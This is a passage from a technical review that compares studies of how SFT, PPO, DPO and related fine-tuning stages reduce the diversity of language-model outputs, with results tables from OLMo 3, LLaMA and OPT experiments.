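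EAD and embedding distance were much lower after PPO than after SFT, while the NLI score hardly differed. Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with five sizes of OPT, an older family of Meta models, and the table shows three of those sizes.

| OPT model | EAD, SFT | EAD, PPO | Embedding distance, SFT | Embedding distance, PPO | NLI, SFT | NLI, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.26 | −1.08 |
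| 1.3 billion | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.12 | −1.00 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.06 | −1.54 |

If all 16 summaries of a post were identical, EAD would be about 1/16, or 0.06. The largest PPO model must therefore have written almost the same summary all 16 times. The NLI score also fell in the OPT models, so the finding that PPO leaves logical variety unchanged holds only for LLaMA.

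Kirk and colleagues trained only the last fifth of each model's layers to save computation, which may have made the collapse worse. A mostly frozen model is less able to match its target distribution exactly, and minimising a reverse KL drops modes when the model cannot match its target.

Across different posts, PPO reduced variety much less. Kirk and colleagues call the drop the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes a model's outputs more alike whatever the input. But the drop was small in LLaMA, and there was none in the largest OPT model, where the SFT and PPO versions both had an embedding distance of 0.73 across posts.

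Best-of-16 selection serves as a control because it uses the same reward model without any reinforcement learning. Across posts, the selected LLaMA summaries were at least about as varied as the SFT model's on EAD and embedding distance, so the reward model's preferences can't fully explain the drop in diversity across posts. The main comparison for a single post, where PPO's effect was far larger, doesn't include best-of-16, so it can't show whether those preferences explain the larger drop.

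### Two results that don't fit the usual story

Kirk and colleagues also tested instruction-following models from the AlpacaFarm project, which had trained LLaMA 7B with SFT and then PPO. They found no meaningful difference in diversity between the SFT and PPO models. They suspect this is because the diversity measures suit outputs of about a sentence. They add that RLHF models write longer answers, which can distort the scores.

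Another possible explanation is the SFT data. The AlpacaFarm SFT model learned from answers written by text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO. If those answers were already uniform, the SFT model would have copied their uniformity, leaving little diversity for PPO to remove. The summarisation model, by contrast, had learned from thousands of Reddit users.

The second odd result is that a stronger KL penalty made the summaries less varied for a given post, and generally worse as well. Kirk and colleagues trained summarisation models with β, which sets the strength of the penalty, at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. The result is odd because a stronger penalty should bring the model closer to the more varied SFT model.

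The target distribution can't easily explain this. When the penalty is strong enough to dominate the reward, the optimum is the SFT model, with all of its variety. The strongly penalised runs apparently didn't reach that optimum, which suggests that the cause lies in the optimisation process. Kirk and colleagues leave the reason to future research. Their result suggests that raising β may not restore variety, even though the formula for the optimum implies that it would.

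### DPO, KTO and ORPO alongside PPO

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to offline methods in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, a student workshop paper. They started from LLaMA 7B after SFT on the AlpacaFarm data and trained separate copies with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on a mixture of instruction-following and safety examples. They also tested best-of-16.

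All the methods scored similarly on an average of the three diversity measures, but they differed in embedding distance. At temperature 1, every preference-trained model except the ORPO one had a lower embedding distance than the SFT model, so PPO, DPO and KTO all reduced variety of meaning somewhat. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the differences were small because they had trained the model only on instruction-following data. The explanation suggested for the AlpacaFarm result above would also apply here, since the SFT data came from the same source.

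The ordinary supervised term in ORPO's loss may have protected variety, or ORPO may simply have changed the model less. One of the safety tests roughly indicates how much each method changed the model's behaviour. The SFT model gave unsafe answers to 91% of the harmful requests in one unfamiliar dataset, compared with 46% after ORPO, 34% after KTO, and about 2% after DPO or PPO. ORPO and KTO had fairly similar effects on this test, but KTO lowered embedding distance and ORPO didn't, so the size of the change probably isn't the whole explanation.

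The study doesn't compare the methods at equal divergence from the SFT model. Janiak and colleagues tuned the PPO penalty to keep the KL divergence below 6, because higher divergence led to many false refusals, and they report no such limit for the other methods. The DPO model also tended to write long answers, while the PPO model was more concise than the SFT model. Ranking the methods by embedding distance would therefore mix the effects of the loss, the divergence from the SFT model and answer length.

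They conclude that adjusting the temperature can partly offset the loss of variety, because every method's outputs became more varied when the temperature rose from 0.1 to 1.0. But the gap in embedding distance between the SFT model and the others remained at 1.0, the highest temperature they tested.

### One base model followed through every stage

Karouzos and colleagues made the broadest comparison, and theirs is also the only one of the three to include the base model. They used OLMo 3, whose developers, the Allen Institute for AI, published both the training data and the model after each stage. From one 7-billion-parameter base model, the institute had trained three lines:

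- The Think line learned from about 2.3 million step-by-step solutions written by two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and then RLVR followed.
- The Instruct line went through the same three stages with different data. Its 2.2 million SFT examples had no reasoning steps and came from a wider range of sources, including three GPT models.
- The RL-Zero line skipped SFT and DPO and applied RLVR directly to the base model, in six variants with different rewards.

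Karouzos and colleagues tested these 13 models on 15 tasks, usually with 500 prompts per task. They removed the Think models' reasoning before scoring, so the figures describe only final answers. The table shows embedding distance on four tasks, then the average over all 15 as a share of the base model's average.

| Task | Base | Think: SFT, DPO, RLVR | Instruct: SFT, DPO, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
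| News summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.090, 0.064, 0.092 | 0.282, 0.083, 0.081 |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.100, 0.089, 0.091 | 0.141, 0.096, 0.090 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.061, 0.052, 0.051 | 0.105, 0.141, 0.078 |
| Predicting program output (CRUXEval) | 0.239 | 0.095, 0.076, 0.090 | 0.218, 0.068, 0.062 |
| Average, share of base | 100% | 38%, 34%, 38% | 62%, 39%, 34% |

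The Think line lost 62% of the base model's variety at SFT and another 4% at DPO. The Instruct line lost 38% at SFT and another 23% at DPO. Both lines ended up with about a third of the original variety, but DPO accounted for more of the loss in the Instruct line.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute DPO's small effect in the Think line to SFT having left little variety to remove. That is part of the explanation, but DPO also removed a smaller share of the variety that remained after SFT, about 11% in the Think model compared with about 37% in the Instruct model. The effect varied by task too, since DPO raised the Instruct model's variety on GSM8K.

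### An SFT stage that increased variety

The institute made the Instruct SFT model by fine-tuning the Think SFT model, rather than the base model, on the broader data. The Think SFT model had only 38% of the base model's variety, and the Instruct SFT model had 62%. On XSum, the embedding distance more than tripled, from 0.090 to 0.282. Supervised fine-tuning therefore reduced variety in one stage and increased it in the next, with the same kind of loss. This fits the theory that SFT moves a model's variety towards that of its training data.

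The two SFT datasets also differ in subject matter and in whether the answers include reasoning, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of data sources. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value variety to collect training answers from many different models rather than one or two. The advice is sensible, but nobody has yet tested it by changing only the number of source models.

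Some of the variety that returned was also of poor quality. The table shows each model's embedding distance and how often a language model judge preferred its summaries to the reference summaries.

| Summaries of | Think SFT | Instruct SFT | Instruct DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 97.2%, 0.083 | 20.0%, 0.223 | 95.4%, 0.075 |
| BBC articles (XSum) | 95.8%, 0.090 | 52.0%, 0.282 | 94.4%, 0.083 |
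| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 32.0%, 0.168 | 72.2%, 0.268 | 70.4%, 0.202 |

On the two news datasets, the Instruct SFT model wrote varied summaries that the judge often disliked. After DPO, the summaries were uniform, and the judge nearly always preferred them. Much of DPO's apparent narrowing may therefore have come from removing bad summaries. This doesn't explain the result on Reddit posts, where DPO cut variety by a quarter but left quality almost unchanged.

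### Does the answer format cause the narrowing?

The Think models reason at length before they answer, and this reasoning might itself lead every attempt to the same conclusion. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by giving them an empty reasoning section, so that the models had to answer at once. The researchers report that variety did not recover on any task at any stage, and conclude that the loss of variety is in the model's weights.

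Their own results support this for most tasks but not for summarisation. For the final Think model, skipping the reasoning raised embedding distance from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts (close to the base model's 0.353), from 0.091 to 0.220 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, and from 0.092 to 0.167 on XSum. On the other twelve tasks it rose by less than 0.05 or fell. The summaries also got much worse. On Reddit posts, the judge preferred them to the references in 12.5% of cases, down from 38.2%. So the weights still allowed varied summaries, though perhaps not good ones.

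### Removing errors or narrowing correct answers

A fine-tuned model can lose variety just by making fewer mistakes, since there are usually more ways to be wrong than right. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance among all answers and among only the correct ones. If the distance falls as much among correct answers as it does overall, fewer mistakes don't explain the loss of variety, but if it barely falls among correct answers, most of the lost variety consisted of errors.

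The estimated genuine share was 83.4% on IFEval, a test of following instructions such as format and length requirements, and 57–64% on mathematics. It was lower on two sets of programming problems, at 38% on MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval. In the detailed results, the shares for the final models are higher on most tasks. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model.

| Task | Correct answers | Distance, all answers | Distance, correct answers | Genuine share |
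|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 45% → 82% | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 52% → 80% | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 19% → 38% | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 18% → 81% | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The last column divides the fall among correct answers by the fall among all answers. The corresponding shares for the final Think model are 95% on IFEval and 65% on MBPP. The order of the tasks is much the same in both sets of figures, but whether most of the narrowing on MBPP was harmless depends on whether the share is 38% or more than 60%.

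The HumanEval figure is the least certain. The distance among correct answers covers only problems that a model solved at least twice in 16 attempts. For a weak model these are mostly easy problems, which may have few distinct solutions. The base model's correct programs may therefore look more alike than they would on the full set, which would make the genuine share too small. The paper also gives two success rates for the base model on HumanEval, 18% in this comparison and 1.6% in another.

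### Why preference-tuned models can look more diverse

Shypula and colleagues reached what seems to be the opposite conclusion, that preference-tuned models can be more diverse than others when a measure counts only outputs of sufficient quality. Applying a rough version of their measure to the OLMo 3 figures shows that the two findings are compatible. This version multiplies the chance that two random answers are both correct by the average distance between correct answers.

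| Task | Base | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.067 | 0.104 | 0.117 |
| GSM8K | 0.037 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| MBPP | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| HumanEval | 0.004 | 0.060 | not calculated |

On every task shown, the fine-tuned models now score higher than the base model because they produce far more correct answers, even though those answers are less varied. The calculation treats all problems as equally hard, so the exact values mean little, but the reversal shows that the ranking depends on whether a measure also gives credit for the number of correct answers.

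A practical test of the lost variety among correct answers is majority voting, a common method that samples several answers to a mathematics problem and takes the most frequent one. With 16 answers, majority voting raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but the final Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Part of the difference is that the Think model had little room to improve.

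Karouzos and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, between two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on the first attempt. The model trained with RLVR directly from the base model gained 15 points from voting. The Think model without its reasoning gained 7 points, and its correct answers were about half as far apart as the RLVR model's.

### Reinforcement learning without the earlier stages

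The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. Karouzos and colleagues treat this as evidence that reinforcement learning can avoid the drop in variety caused by SFT and DPO, and suggest that removing KL penalties may help prevent it.

A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning barely changed most of these models, so they kept most of their variety. Their accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 50% to 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time.

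One variant did change a great deal on HumanEval. After a longer run with programming rewards, it solved about 66% of the problems on the first attempt. The embedding distance over all its answers was slightly higher than the base model's, at 0.439 against 0.411. Among its correct programs, however, the distance was only 0.071, compared with 0.123 for the base model and 0.091 for the Instruct model. The base model's figure is uncertain for the reasons given above, but this case is not evidence that reinforcement learning keeps correct answers varied once it has made a model good at a task.

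The same RLVR method, without a KL penalty, also had opposite effects at the end of the other two lines. It raised the Think line's average variety by 4% of the base model's and lowered the Instruct line's by 5%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think model was already so narrow that reinforcement learning could only broaden it. The missing penalty can't by itself explain both the gain and the loss.

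They also report that more specific rewards cause more narrowing: the variant trained with instruction-following rewards kept 99% of the base model's variety, and the one trained with programming rewards kept 88%. The pattern is weaker than it seems, because the 99% depends heavily on one task, CRUXEval, where the instruction-following variant was twice as varied as the base model. Without that task, its average is about 93%. The variant trained with general rewards, the least specific kind, kept only about 85%, less than either of the other two.

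### Limits of the OLMo 3 comparison

All 13 models belong to one family and are the same size, so the percentages may not hold for other models. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. A lower temperature usually concentrates a spread-out distribution more than one that is already narrow, so the base model's advantage might be larger at temperature 1.0.

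More importantly, none of the three lines includes RLHF in its usual form. The reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty and used rewards from automatic checks where possible, while DPO used the preference data. The study therefore can't show whether PPO with a learned reward model would have narrowed OLMo 3 more than DPO did. Kirk and colleagues tested that form of PPO, but on much older models and without DPO.

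### What finished models can and can't show

Many people know about the loss of variety from studies that compare finished models. West and Potts (2025), in *Base models beat aligned models at randomness and creativity*, found that base models produced more diverse outputs than aligned models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that aligned models across many families and sizes produced very similar outputs.

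Such studies are good evidence that the problem is widespread, but they can't determine which method is responsible. In the OLMo 3 results, the two final models kept similar shares of the base model's variety, 38% and 34%, but the losses occurred at different stages. Nearly all of the Think line's loss came at SFT, while more than a third of the Instruct line's loss came at DPO. Comparing only the base model with the final models would miss this difference.

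Outsiders usually can't sample from a closed model's base model or intermediate versions, or find out its training data, the order of its training stages or the strength of any KL penalty. Text-davinci-002 was an early example of this problem. It is also hard to tell why two companies' models are similar. The companies may use the same kind of objective, their labellers may have similar tastes, or both may have trained on text from the same older chatbot.

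### The results side by side

The table includes an earlier result from Yang and colleagues because they applied DPO and PPO to the same SFT model. Each row compares a model with the one in the second column.

| Method | Compared with | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, summaries (Kirk and colleagues) | SFT on human summaries | EAD, embedding distance | Large fall |
| PPO, instructions (Kirk and colleagues) | SFT on text-davinci-003 answers | EAD, embedding distance, NLI | No meaningful difference |
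| PPO, DPO, KTO (Janiak and colleagues) | SFT on AlpacaFarm data | Embedding distance | Lower for all three |
| ORPO (Janiak and colleagues) | SFT on AlpacaFarm data | Embedding distance | No fall |
| DPO and PPO (Yang and colleagues) | The same SFT model | Branching factor | 2.35 to 2.17 for both |
| SFT, two teachers (Karouzos and colleagues) | Base model | Embedding distance | 100% to 38% |
| SFT, mixed sources (Karouzos and colleagues) | SFT model with two teachers | Embedding distance | 38% to 62% |
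| DPO, Think line (Karouzos and colleagues) | Think SFT model | Embedding distance | 38% to 34% |
| DPO, Instruct line (Karouzos and colleagues) | Instruct SFT model | Embedding distance | 62% to 39% |
| RLVR after DPO (Karouzos and colleagues) | DPO models | Embedding distance | Think 34% to 38%, Instruct 39% to 34% |
| RLVR alone (Karouzos and colleagues) | Base model | Embedding distance | 100% to 93% |

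The starting model explains many of the differences. Preference training removed the most variety when SFT had left plenty, as in Kirk and colleagues' summaries and the Instruct line. It removed little when the SFT data came from one or two earlier models, as in AlpacaFarm and the Think line. Researchers who start with a varied SFT model will therefore tend to attribute the loss of variety to RLHF or DPO, while those who start with a base model and narrow SFT data will tend to attribute it to SFT.

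The stage at which most of the drop appears also depends on the type of measure. It was SFT in Yang and colleagues' figures, which average over single tokens, but DPO when Li, Zhu and colleagues measured the style of whole continuations of one story opening. The chat template may have contributed to the SFT results in both studies. But SFT can also make each next word more predictable while leaving several different stories possible, and preference training can then make one kind of story dominant.

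Other studies divide along similar lines. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found that variety in narrative writing dropped most at the DPO stage. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing mode collapse in the fine-tuning of large language models*, attributed the loss of variety in creative tasks to the reward-based step. Dang and colleagues found that SFT alone reduced variety in mathematics. Correct solutions to a school mathematics problem are already similar, so SFT on repeated examples can make a model settle on one of them. A story prompt allows far more varied responses, and much of that variety can survive until training on labellers' preferences favours one style.

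The most relevant evidence on whether RLHF is special comes from direct comparisons of PPO with DPO, and the table has only two. Yang and colleagues found the same fall for both methods, and Janiak and colleagues found that both lowered embedding distance. Neither study matched the two methods for distance from the SFT model, so a moderate difference between the methods could have gone unnoticed. A difference as large as the one between SFT on narrow data and SFT on broad data would have been harder to miss.
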